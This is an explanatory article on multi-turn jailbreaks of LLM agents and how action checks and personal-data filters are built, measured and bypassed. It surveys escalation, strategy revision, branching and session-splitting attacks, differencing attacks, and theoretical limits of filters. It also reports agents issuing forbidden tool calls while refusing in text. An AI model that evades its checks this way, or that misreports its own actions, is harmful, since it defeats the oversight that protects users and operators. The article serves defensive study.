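# Multi-turn bypass of action checks and personal-data filters in LLM agents

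## How agents are guarded, and what counts as a bypass

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that can also use software tools to act outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Many agents also handle personal data, so developers add guardrails, a loose term for any safeguards, inside or outside the model, that limit what an agent says or does. Two kinds are common in agents that serve customers. An action check decides whether a particular use of a tool is authorised for this user, resource and purpose. A personal-data filter detects personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and card numbers, and blocks or masks it.

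Attackers can try to get past action checks and personal-data filters in a single message, or they can spread the attempt over several turns (a turn is one user message with the agent's reply), a whole session (one continuous conversation) or several sessions. Researchers use the term "multi-turn jailbreak" for an attempt to make the model break its own rules through a series of messages. The software-security organisation OWASP (2025) listed tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege among its top ten risks for agents. It can be hard to tell whether an attempt has worked, because an agent can fail at several points.

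### The agent loop

An online shop might have a support agent with two tools, one that looks up a customer's record and one that issues refunds. Under the shop's rules, customers may see only their own records. Refunds may go only to the person who placed the order, may not exceed the price, and need a member of staff if they are above £200.

A logged-in customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software sends this message to the model, along with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of the two tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names the lookup tool and the customer's number. No tool has run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The shop's code takes the arguments from the request, queries the database and sends the result back to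 the model. The model then requests a refund of £40, the code pays it and sends back a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer, which ends the loop. This single turn for the customer took two tool calls and three passes through the model.

On each pass, the code resends the earlier conversation along with the new tool results. A customer's early message can therefore still influence a refund many turns later, but a safeguard may receive only the newest message, in which case its observation scope is one turn.

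The shop controls what happens between the request and its execution, so it can put a check there. This doesn't apply to web search and a few other tools, which Anthropic's own servers run, usually before the developer's application receives anything.

### Action checks

The simplest action check is an instruction in the system prompt, such as telling the model to refund only the customer's own orders. It is quick to write and can cover cases that would be too hard to express in code, but it leaves enforcement to the same model that reads the attacker's messages. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models with tools from regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, varying only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the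 most sensitive. Prompt wording can therefore reduce forbidden tool calls, but a safeguard this sensitive to wording is hard to rely on.

A developer can instead have a second model make the decision. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), for instance, the runtime blocks any call to a tool that changes data until a second model authorises it, which that model may do only once facts confirmed by other tools meet the policy's conditions. A model can assess less clear-cut matters, such as whether the story about the kettle is consistent. But it is still a language model, and it often reads text that the attacker wrote. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that LLM-based detectors are themselves open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

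The remaining option is a deterministic check, which is ordinary code that runs between the tool call and its execution. It gives the same verdict for the same request and the same records, regardless of the conversation. In the shop, a short function would fetch the order from the database, compare its owner with the logged-in account and compare the refund with the price. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version that allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition holds, and all the evidence loads without error, so missing data blocks the call. The evidence comes from the live database and a log of earlier events, so the model can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed.

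They also sort forbidden calls into five kinds, which carry over easily to refunds:

- The call is malformed, or names a tool the agent doesn't have.
- It clashes with the present state, as when the shop has already refunded the order.
- An earlier step is missing, for example reading the order first.
- It lacks authority, because the order is someone else's or the customer never confirmed.
- The policy rules it out even with everyone's consent, as with a non-refundable item.

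Lack of authority was the most common kind in their customer-service tests, at 572 of the 1,702 calls that the system stopped.

A check of this sort has to look at the arguments as well as the tool's name. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the rule only lists the tool as allowed, the model can fill in any recipient. Some designs combine code with a model to check such details. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only labels features of the call, such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed policy rules then determine the verdict. The model's task is narrower than judging the whole case, but a wrong label would still produce a wrong verdict.

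Code can't determine the purpose of a request. The shop's database doesn't record whether the kettle really was broken. This is one reason for human oversight, which OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments. The software pauses the run before the tool executes and resumes it after someone approves or rejects the call.

A developer can leave an agent unguarded without noticing. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that in its toolkit, a guardrail on user input runs only for the first agent in a chain, and a guardrail on output runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop has a triage agent that passes customers to a refund agent, an input guardrail would cover only the triage agent, so the developer would need to attach a separate check to the refund tool. By default, guardrails also run alongside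 the main agent, so one that triggers late may still block a reply but won't necessarily stop a payment.

### Personal-data filters

The oldest personal-data filters match patterns. A regular expression, which describes the form of a piece of text, can quickly find an email address or a sixteen-digit card number, and anyone can read the rule to see why it flagged a piece of text. Names don't follow a fixed pattern like this. *PRvL* (2025) calls rule-based methods fast and interpretable but extremely limited, because finding personal data requires understanding language and context. Named-entity recognition partly addresses this limitation by using a model trained on labelled text to mark words that refer to people, places or organisations. Microsoft's Presidio, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) treats as current practice for companies, combines patterns with named-entity recognition.

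Developers can also train a language model to find personal data, as *PRvL* does. *RedactionBench* (2026) found that models designed for labelling text did better than small language models fine-tuned for the task, despite being even smaller.

When a filter finds personal data, it can block the whole message or mask the item. Presidio can replace the item with a placeholder or a hash (a scrambled code computed from the original), or mask part of it. Each of these can make the text unfit for its legitimate use, and a filter that masks ordinary words such as "kettle" is not much use to a shop. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore scored four designs, including plain patterns and Presidio, on the share of personal data they caught and the share of ordinary business terms they left alone.

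The shop could run a filter on what the customer types, on the record that the lookup returns, or on the reply before it goes out. An output filter leaves the full record in the model's context for the rest of the session, so it has to succeed again on every later turn. It also doesn't catch data sent in the arguments of a tool call, such as a call to an email tool. If the record is masked before it reaches the model, the model can't disclose the hidden values because it never received them. But the agent then can't read the customer's address back to confirm a delivery, unless code outside the model puts the real value into the reply.

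Personal-data filters recognise a type of data, but the shop's rule is about who may have it. A customer is entitled to see their own address, but showing it to anyone else is a breach. The filter must either hide everybody's address or check who is asking, which makes it an action check on the lookup tool. Guardrails therefore need proper authentication and authorisation beside them, as OpenAI's guide says.

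### Jailbreaks, injections and unauthorised actions

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's output. The attacker in a direct prompting attack is the system's primary user, such as a customer who tries to talk a shop's agent into refunding a stranger's order. Most people in the field now use "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. A supplier might, for example, hide instructions to the shop's agent in a product description. The attacker is then usually a third party, and NIST notes that the user is often the victim.

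Older papers may use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking as well. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that a NIST taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, and later repeated the point in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). NIST's 2025 glossary gives the two terms separate entries, but it calls the hidden-instruction kind "indirect" prompt injection and allows for a direct kind that the user types.

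Both attacks exploit the same weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C concludes that designers should focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system does than on keeping bad text away from the model. The argument is about injected content, but it seems to apply just as well to a persuasive customer.

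Much jailbreak research tests whether a model will write forbidden text, such as instructions for a weapon, which a reader can judge harmful from the words alone. The wording of a £40 refund request doesn't show whether the refund is right, because that depends on the database record of who placed the order. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accordingly place a model's failure to hold to its safety training on a different layer from an agent acting beyond its caller's authority, and they argue that the two need different evidence. An attack on the shop might succeed because the agent believes a polite lie, without containing any sentence that a filter for harmful content would flag.

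### Refusal, request, execution

A bypass of the shop's safeguards looks different at each point in the loop.

| Point in the loop | Safeguard | What a bypass would be |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Filter that masks card numbers | A card number reaches the model |
| The model chooses a tool call | Refund rules in the system prompt | The model requests a refund on someone else's order |
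| The call waits to run | Judge model, or code that compares order and login | The refund goes through |
| The record comes back | Filter that masks fields the task doesn't need | A masked field's contents enter the model's context |
| The reply goes out | Output filter | A stranger's address appears in the reply |

A refusal, a tool request and an executed action are separate outcomes, and researchers have to state which of them they counted. If a shop's model requests the wrong refund and the code blocks it, the model has broken its rule but the shop has lost no money. The transcript can also look fine when the shop has lost money, because the model may write "I can't do that" after the code has already paid the refund.

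The same safeguard can look useless if attempted calls are scored and successful if only executed calls are scored. Cartagena and Teixeira scored a run as safe in its actions if the model attempted no forbidden call, and as safe in its text if the final reply refused and contained none of the personal data they had planted. They called safe text combined with an attempted forbidden call a "GAP", and counted 219 such cases across the six models even with extra safety instructions in the system prompt. They then added code that blocked forbidden calls and masked personal data in tool results. Less information leaked, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

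Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs of matched harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) looked within single runs for cases where a model declined in words after it had already issued the retrieval call, and reported a rate of 33.6% across seven models. Both studies used open-weight models, and the five in *Behavior Beyond Text* had at most 70 billion parameters. The exact rates may therefore not carry over to today's strongest systems, but the need to examine the calls themselves does.

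### Two error rates

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, checks whether the policy permitted the action in each run and whether the agent carried it out. An agent can be wrong by doing something prohibited or by refusing something permitted.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as having broken the rule under test. If a tester makes 20 attempts to get a stranger's refund and the shop pays 3 times, the rate is 15%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests or sessions that a safeguard blocks or flags. If it blocks 6 of 200 legitimate requests, the false alarm rate is 3%.

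Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests in a day and 20 of them are attacks. A safeguard that stops 17 of the attacks but also stops 3% of honest customers would turn away about 300 honest customers, so roughly 19 in every 20 people it turns away did nothing wrong.

It is easy to improve either the attack success rate or the success rate on legitimate tasks at the expense of the other. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, their checks cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of that fall occurred because the set-up gave the agent no permission to change anything. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, success on them stayed the same.

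An agent can also look safe because it is bad at its tasks. Command R 7B made an unsafe call on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest figure among the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, but it made a tool call on only 11% of those requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) showed the effect directly with agents that operate phones. Taking away their screenshots cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, but raised the share of cases in which the agent did nothing relevant from 35.3% to 77.0%.

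The scoring rule matters at least as much. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports 14,294 trials in which planted text was meant to get agents to delete files. The attack success rate was 1.21% under the rule fixed in advance, which counted only deletions aimed at the protected folder or something inside it. For the same trials, the rate was 12.9% when deletions of a parent folder, which would also remove the protected one, were included, and 20.2% when any deletion counted. The first version of the paper reported only the 1.21%, and Leong's correction warns readers not to cite that version for its headline results. Scoring rules can also produce false alarms. The ones Gupta and colleagues used to spot unsafe calls also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so an unsafe rate of a few percent could be partly noise.

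The success rate also depends on what a study counts as one attempt. A ten-turn conversation that ends in one payout scores 100% if the study counts the whole conversation as one attempt, but 10% if it counts each of the ten messages. If each try at the shop's refund has an independent 15% chance, an attacker who can start five fresh sessions has about a 56% chance of at least one payout.

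## What theory says about filtering one message at a time

An attacker who opens five fresh sessions has a better chance of success simply because they get more attempts. A series of messages can also succeed because permitted answers add up to a forbidden one, or because a filter that uses less compute than the model can't recognise a harmful message. There are mathematical results on all three, but some of their assumptions fit a shop's support agent much better than others.

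### Permitted answers that add up

Suppose a company's HR assistant will give the average pay of any group of staff but never one person's pay. Someone asks for the average of a ten-person team and gets £40,000. They then ask for the average of the nine members other than Dana and get £38,000. The team earns £400,000 in total (10 × £40,000) and the nine earn £342,000 (9 × £38,000), so Dana earns £58,000. Neither answer states any one person's pay, so a personal-data filter would find nothing to mask.

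This is a differencing attack, a well-known problem in statistical disclosure. Requiring larger groups doesn't help, because subtracting exact averages works just as well with groups of 10,000 and 9,999 staff. *Diffix*, a paper on anonymising databases, cites a 1979 result that an analyst with no prior knowledge can infer a lot about individuals from a database that enforces a minimum group size but gives exact answers. The second question doesn't have to mention Dana. OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from an open-source privacy project, describes how an attacker can use harmless-looking conditions that exclude only one person.

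*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that any complex text consists of smaller pieces and a structure that joins them. If a user knows the structure and can get each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one output at a time will pass every piece. A more accurate filter wouldn't fix this, because each piece is permitted on its own.

The argument applies only if the user knows how to join the pieces but doesn't already know what they contain. A user could spell out a forbidden text with a model that outputs single letters, but only if they already had the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the practical risk has to be judged case by case. They also point out that a tool may join the pieces, for example an email tool that combines outputs that are harmless separately. The attacker might then need to know less, so the problem looks worse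 for agents than for chatbots.

An attack success rate can miss this kind of failure because no single output breaks a rule. Glukhov, Han and colleagues later measured how much more confident the attacker becomes in the forbidden answer, in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). If the attacker gave that answer probability p₀ before the conversation and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2.0, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02.

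They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with a filter on both the questions and the answers. On biology, with one small model as the attacker, splitting the question into innocuous parts leaked 0.95 on average, against 0.43 for an established jailbreaking method. It also triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, against 1.15. With the same attacker, the advantage of splitting the question was not statistically significant on chemistry. The models were small and are now old, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

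The 2024 paper also bounds the leakage from a series of interactions. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of each interaction below ε, then k interactions leak at most kε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. Limiting each interaction therefore still limits the total leakage, but the guarantee weakens as the series gets longer.

One safeguard that meets such a limit returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the worst expected leakage from any question. Suppose the worst question has an expected leakage of 0.5, the answers are independent, and the developer wants to leak at most 0.1 over ten questions. Then ε is 0.01 per question and t is 2%, so honest users also get a real answer only 2% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when honest users want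 much the same information as attackers. The developer also has to specify in advance which answers are forbidden and what attackers might already believe, which is much easier for information about pay than for dangerous knowledge in general.

### Auditing the questions or blurring the answers

An obvious defence in the pay example is query auditing, where the system compares each new question with the earlier ones and refuses to answer if the answers together would disclose private information. It would give the average for ten staff, then refuse to give the average for nine. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a refusal can itself disclose information, and that the comparison can take an infeasible amount of computation. If users can phrase questions in a rich enough language, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two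 questions form a differencing attack.

A refusal can itself disclose someone's pay. Suppose three people earn £40,000 on average and someone asks for the highest salary. If the auditor refuses only when the true answer would reveal somebody's pay, a refusal means that the highest salary is also £40,000, so all three earn exactly that. The auditor can avoid this by deciding from the questions and earlier answers, without looking at the true answer. The person asking could then predict the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the auditor must now refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal somebody's pay, so it rejects many questions whose true answers would be harmless.

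Auditing also needs the full history. If two colleagues ask one question each, or one person uses two accounts, an auditor that keeps a separate history for each account will pass both questions. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) discusses these problems for TableBuilder, the Australian statistics office's online tool for making tables from survey and census data. Its operators could cap the number of queries per user, but it isn't clear how many are safe. They could also audit the logs, but it is extremely difficult to tell whether a series of queries is an attack.

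The other response is to add random noise to the answers. A naive version of this fails because anyone can repeat a question and average out the noise. Reusing the first answer when a question is repeated doesn't solve the problem, according to *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, because differently worded questions can mean the same thing.

Differential privacy sets the noise according to how much one person's record could change the answer, an approach that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, set out. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

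Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, including Dana's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, whatever else the attacker knows.

Noise distorts the average for a small group much more than for a large one. If salaries run from zero to £100,000, one person can change the team's total by up to £100,000, so the standard noise added to the total for ε = 1 averages about £100,000. That shifts the average pay of ten people by around £10,000, but the average pay of 1,000 people by only about £100. Several questions have to share one privacy budget, so splitting the same total ε evenly between two questions doubles the noise on each.

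OpenDP's tutorial tests this on 1,000 Californian incomes, with a total ε of 1 split over two questions. The attacker's subtraction gives $2,586,576 for a person whose real income was zero. An honest analyst gets an average of $31,825 when the true average is $34,414, an error of about 8%.

No method avoids this trade-off entirely. Dwork and Roth state as a general law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". In one version of the result, each person has one secret bit, and an attacker asks how many people in each subset have a bit of 1. If the noise added to each answer never exceeds E, an attacker who asks about every subset can reconstruct all but at most 4E of the bits.

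Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, but a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's official guidance on the subject. The technique would suit an agent's tool that returns statistics about many people, but not the shop's lookup tool, which has to return one customer's exact address.

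### Repeated attempts

Even without combining any answers, an attacker can simply keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a filter stops 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 64%. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt.

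The same arithmetic applies to honest customers. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, independently each time, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of legitimate 20-message conversations. A developer therefore can't make a per-message filter much stricter without interrupting many ordinary conversations.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against jailbreak attempts on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt's success rate rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over all prompts rose much more slowly, because p differed between prompts and was tiny for some.

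Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula is therefore a mistake. If one of ten forbidden requests succeeds 20% of the time and the other nine never do, the average is 2%, as before. But after 50 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded with that one request and none of the others, so the average is 10% rather than the 64% the formula gives.

Attempts are not always independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later attempts, so the formula gives too low a figure. Within one session, the model also sees the earlier turns, which could make it more cautious or more compliant. An account that locks after five refusals limits n. If a deterministic check has refused a request, it will refuse the same request again unless the records have changed.

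The outcomes of repeated attempts can also be correlated. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates the number of fresh variants of a prompt from the number of replies the attacker samples for each variant. Some variants are much likelier to work than others, so repeated tries with one poor variant succeed less often than the formula predicts. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to attacks with up to 100 variants, and it predicted the success rate at 10,000. Biroli also disputes the simple power law that earlier studies had fitted to the average success rate, which matters to anyone who extrapolates from a small test to a persistent attacker. The study covers only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and it excludes attacks that adapt to earlier replies, as many multi-turn jailbreaks do.

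### Filters weaker than the model

So far, the filter could in principle have judged each message correctly. Other results concern messages that a filter can't judge. One of these, in *LLM Censorship*, assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user asks for, such as encryption. A filter that sees only the output can't determine which transformations the user can undo. Any permitted text might therefore be a transformed version of a forbidden one, so a filter meant to block forbidden meanings has to block everything or nothing. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also sees the user's request.

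Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used time-lock puzzles to prove a result about filters on the prompt itself. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. The best-known kind asks for r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in sequence, so extra processors don't help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. It is a standard assumption in cryptography that nobody else can.

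In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't detect that the instruction is there. The attack needs only one message, so letting the filter read the whole conversation wouldn't remove the limit.

The theorem proves that, for some models, no such filter works. It doesn't prove that any model now on sale is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real ones, as in 2016, when an attacker used a seemingly artificial flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million. The warning is fair, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

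They also prove theorems against more powerful filters, but these need stronger assumptions about the model or the harm. One shows that an attacker who shares a secret key with the model can defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, every practical filter). Another applies to output filters, including those that run for longer than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly.

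This doesn't rule out filters that can inspect the model's internal workings, or prompt filters about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues are sceptical of powerful prompt filters because developers would have to align the filter too, and if they could do that, they could use the filter in place of the model. This argument seems weaker for agents, because a second model that sees only the refund request and the order record has a narrower job than the first, and the attacker has less opportunity to persuade it.

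Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in real models. As they gave their filters more computation, the rate of harmful output fell but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harmful outputs with a keyword rule, which may have mislabelled the remaining cases. They also argue that safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible. Even if they are right, the probability could be too small to matter. If each attempt had a one in a billion chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about one in 20 million.

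### Real attacks and checks on actions

These results don't give a success rate for real attacks, which has to come from experiments and incident records. The repetition formula needs a value for p, and the intractability theorems prove that hard cases exist but not how often an attacker would find one.

It is also unclear how far the limits on filtering text apply to checks on actions. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. A refund is close to that case, because code can look up who placed the order and what it cost, and a hidden instruction in the conversation can't change either fact.

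Composition is still a problem for actions. The shop's rule sends refunds above £200 to a member of staff, but two refunds of £150 on the same order would each pass a check that covers only one call at a time. The code has to include earlier refunds on the order in the total. That is far easier than tracking everything a user might infer from a conversation, but someone has to think of it for each rule. The HR assistant's averages are harder to protect, because the caller may be authorised to make every request and the disclosure comes from combining the answers.

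Tools that run arbitrary programs are even harder to check. Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is real in practice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, which would restrict the files and accounts a program can reach without requiring a prediction of what it will do.

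## The known multi-turn techniques and how reviews classify them

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) sorted 45 published methods for jailbreaking a model over several messages into four overlapping groups. Their paper, *SoK*, is a "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review paper in computer security. They grouped the methods by how the attacker spreads a harmful goal over the interaction, rather than by the wording of the messages. They also considered how much of the interaction a safeguard would have to see to notice the goal.

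### From human testers to automated attackers

People were attacking chatbots over several turns well before ChatGPT. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowdworkers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply that a classifier would mark as safe. They wrote 3,000 such replies. The paper's premise was that a remark can be innocuous by itself but very offensive in context. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with bots and marked each reply as safe or unsafe, which produced 5,784 dialogues. The workers' methods were often crude, and more than 42% of the dialogues contained at least three human messages that were unsafe or probing.

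The earliest methods in the 2026 review date from February 2024. Crescendo, probably the best known, followed in April. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all at Microsoft, described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack starts with a harmless general question and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. They contrast this with an earlier method that writes all of the attacker's turns in advance. In the same paper, they test Crescendo by hand and present a tool that automates it.

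In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues tested how well experienced people could jailbreak models without automation. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, a data company that runs commercial red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Up to three red teamers tried each of 240 harmful requests through a chat interface. Each had 30 minutes and no information from the others' attempts. Human reviewers and then a GPT-4o classifier checked the apparent successes. The released dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, or about five per conversation, without the models' replies.

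About 92% of the successful attempts on those requests took more than one turn. The red teamers could use as many turns as they liked, so this doesn't show that they needed more than one. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the defences failed partly because developers often train models to refuse using short, single-turn conversations. They also labelled each success with one of seven tactics. Six of these, such as presenting a request as urgent or fictional, could fit in a single message. The seventh requires several turns by definition, because it uses a series of messages that seem harmless separately but add up to a harmful request.

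Human red teaming on this scale is expensive, and later researchers tried to match it with software. *AMT-X* (2026) describes several of these automated attackers. In GOAT (October 2024), a language model chooses among known techniques on each turn. In X-Teaming (April 2025), several models plan and improve an attack together. Most of the 45 methods in the review date from 2025 or 2026. The attacks from X-Teaming and another method, ActorAttack, also became training data for safer models.

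### How the review chose and coded the methods

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues searched preprint servers, conference sites and digital libraries, and followed citations backwards and forwards. They last updated the search on 10 August 2026. Their queries combined terms for the interaction (such as "multi-turn" or "adaptive"), the attack, the type of system and the mechanism. To qualify, a method needed at least two attacker messages with the model's replies, or several coordinated conversations. They excluded single prompts that contain an invented dialogue and prompt-injection studies that didn't measure a jailbreak.

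The search produced 60 distinct records. Excluding four left 45 attack methods and 11 surveys, benchmarks and similar papers for comparison. Sixty is few for such broad queries, so much of the selection probably happened before the records were counted. This makes it hard to tell how many relevant methods the search missed.

Each method received every group label that applied to it. A second reviewer checked the labels and agreed with the first on 40 of the 45 methods before they discussed the rest. If both had assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the final table, they would have agreed on about 15, so the agreement is good. The five disputes were mainly about whether an attack revised its strategy during the conversation or only beforehand, and about when several conversations count as coordinated. The counts for groups that depend on those distinctions are therefore less certain.

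### Four overlapping groups

The review labels 45 methods by whether they escalate gradually within a dialogue, revise the attacker's strategy, explore several branches, or split a goal across sessions. Only 12 methods have a single label. Escalation and revision occur together in 28, and every branching method also has the revision label. The labels are therefore more useful for describing the parts of an attack than for sorting attacks into types.

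**Gradual escalation.** Forty methods use earlier turns to change how the model interprets a later request. Besides Crescendo, they include Foot-in-the-Door (2025), named after the psychological tactic of getting someone to agree to a small request so that they are more likely to agree to a larger one. Russinovich and colleagues think Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to pay attention to recent text, especially its own. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues add two possible weaknesses, gradual drift from the original instructions and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies. This group also includes methods that break a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions within one conversation.

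Microsoft said in April 2024 that its usual filters had missed Crescendo because no single message was a threat and keywords weren't enough to identify the harm. Each message asked for only a little more than the model had just provided, so the pattern was clear only when the messages were read together. A defender can look for that pattern in the direction of the whole conversation, for example in how far the latest request has moved from the first one.

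The review classifies thirty-two methods as **strategy revision**, meaning that they plan and adjust the attacker's strategy while the goal stays the same. GOAT and X-Teaming both use language models that read the target's replies and change their approach after a failure. Other methods use an optimisation algorithm with a score for each reply. The advantage of these methods is that the attacker learns from refusals, and the review doesn't propose a separate model weakness for them.

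A defender could look for the same goal returning in different forms after refusals. The group's name doesn't fit three of its members, because they follow a plan that their designers fixed in advance and never revise anything during the conversation.

**Branching.** Eight methods explore several related conversations and use the results of one to decide what to try in another. Tempest (March 2025) does this with a tree search. *THRD* (2026) reports that Tempest tracks how a model's minor concessions build up into a violation of its rules. The proposed weakness is therefore partial compliance, where a model declines the main request but still provides something useful.

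Each branch can look ordinary, so the sign of an attack is a set of conversations that share a goal or opening and then diverge. A defender may not have records of all of them. In the manual tests of Crescendo, when a model refused, Russinovich and colleagues often edited the message and resent it where the interface allowed this. A log that keeps only the final version of such a conversation would omit the refusals.

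The review counts the Scale AI study as branching, which is debatable. The review's definition requires information from one conversation to guide another, but the study's red teamers didn't share information. The label could still be right if it refers to what each person learned from their own failed attempts.

**Session splitting.** Three methods divide the goal into parts, send each part to a separate session and combine the results elsewhere. They include *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer* (March 2025) and context-fractured decomposition (June 2026), which targets agents with tools and combines the parts through files or other stored outputs. This is a practical version of the argument by Glukhov and colleagues that permitted pieces can add up to a forbidden whole. The weakness is mainly in the surrounding system, because a model that receives only one session has no access to the others.

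Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied attacks split across user accounts, a tactic real attackers have used. They argue that even when the attacker disguises each part, the parts share subtle features because they serve the same goal. A defender could group similar requests from different accounts and look for groups with several mildly suspicious requests, none of which would justify an alarm alone.

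### Other ways to classify the attacks

Other papers divide the field differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes jailbreaks along four overlapping axes: optimising individual tokens (the small units of text that models process), manipulating a prompt's meaning, interacting over multiple turns and exploiting tools. An attack on the shop's refund tool could involve both of the last two. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has a more detailed scheme, with 17 mechanisms in eight categories, but it covers only single-turn attacks. A good result on that benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of resistance to any of the four groups in the review.

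*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) separates methods that search for the next message during a conversation from those that train an attack model beforehand. It also examines how much of the earlier history an attack still needs once its later messages exist. If an attack needs very little of that history, a filter may be able to recognise it from its last few messages, however long the conversation was.

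*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks an attack into five components: its overall strategy, how it writes messages, how it judges replies, how it rewrites messages that fail, and how it decides whether to continue, retry or stop. This breakdown suits experiments better than the review's groups because a researcher can change one component and keep the others fixed. How a method is classified also depends on definitions. *MT-JailBench* lists a step in Foot-in-the-Door that rewrites refused messages, but the review gives that method only the escalation label, presumably because rewording a message doesn't change the overall plan.

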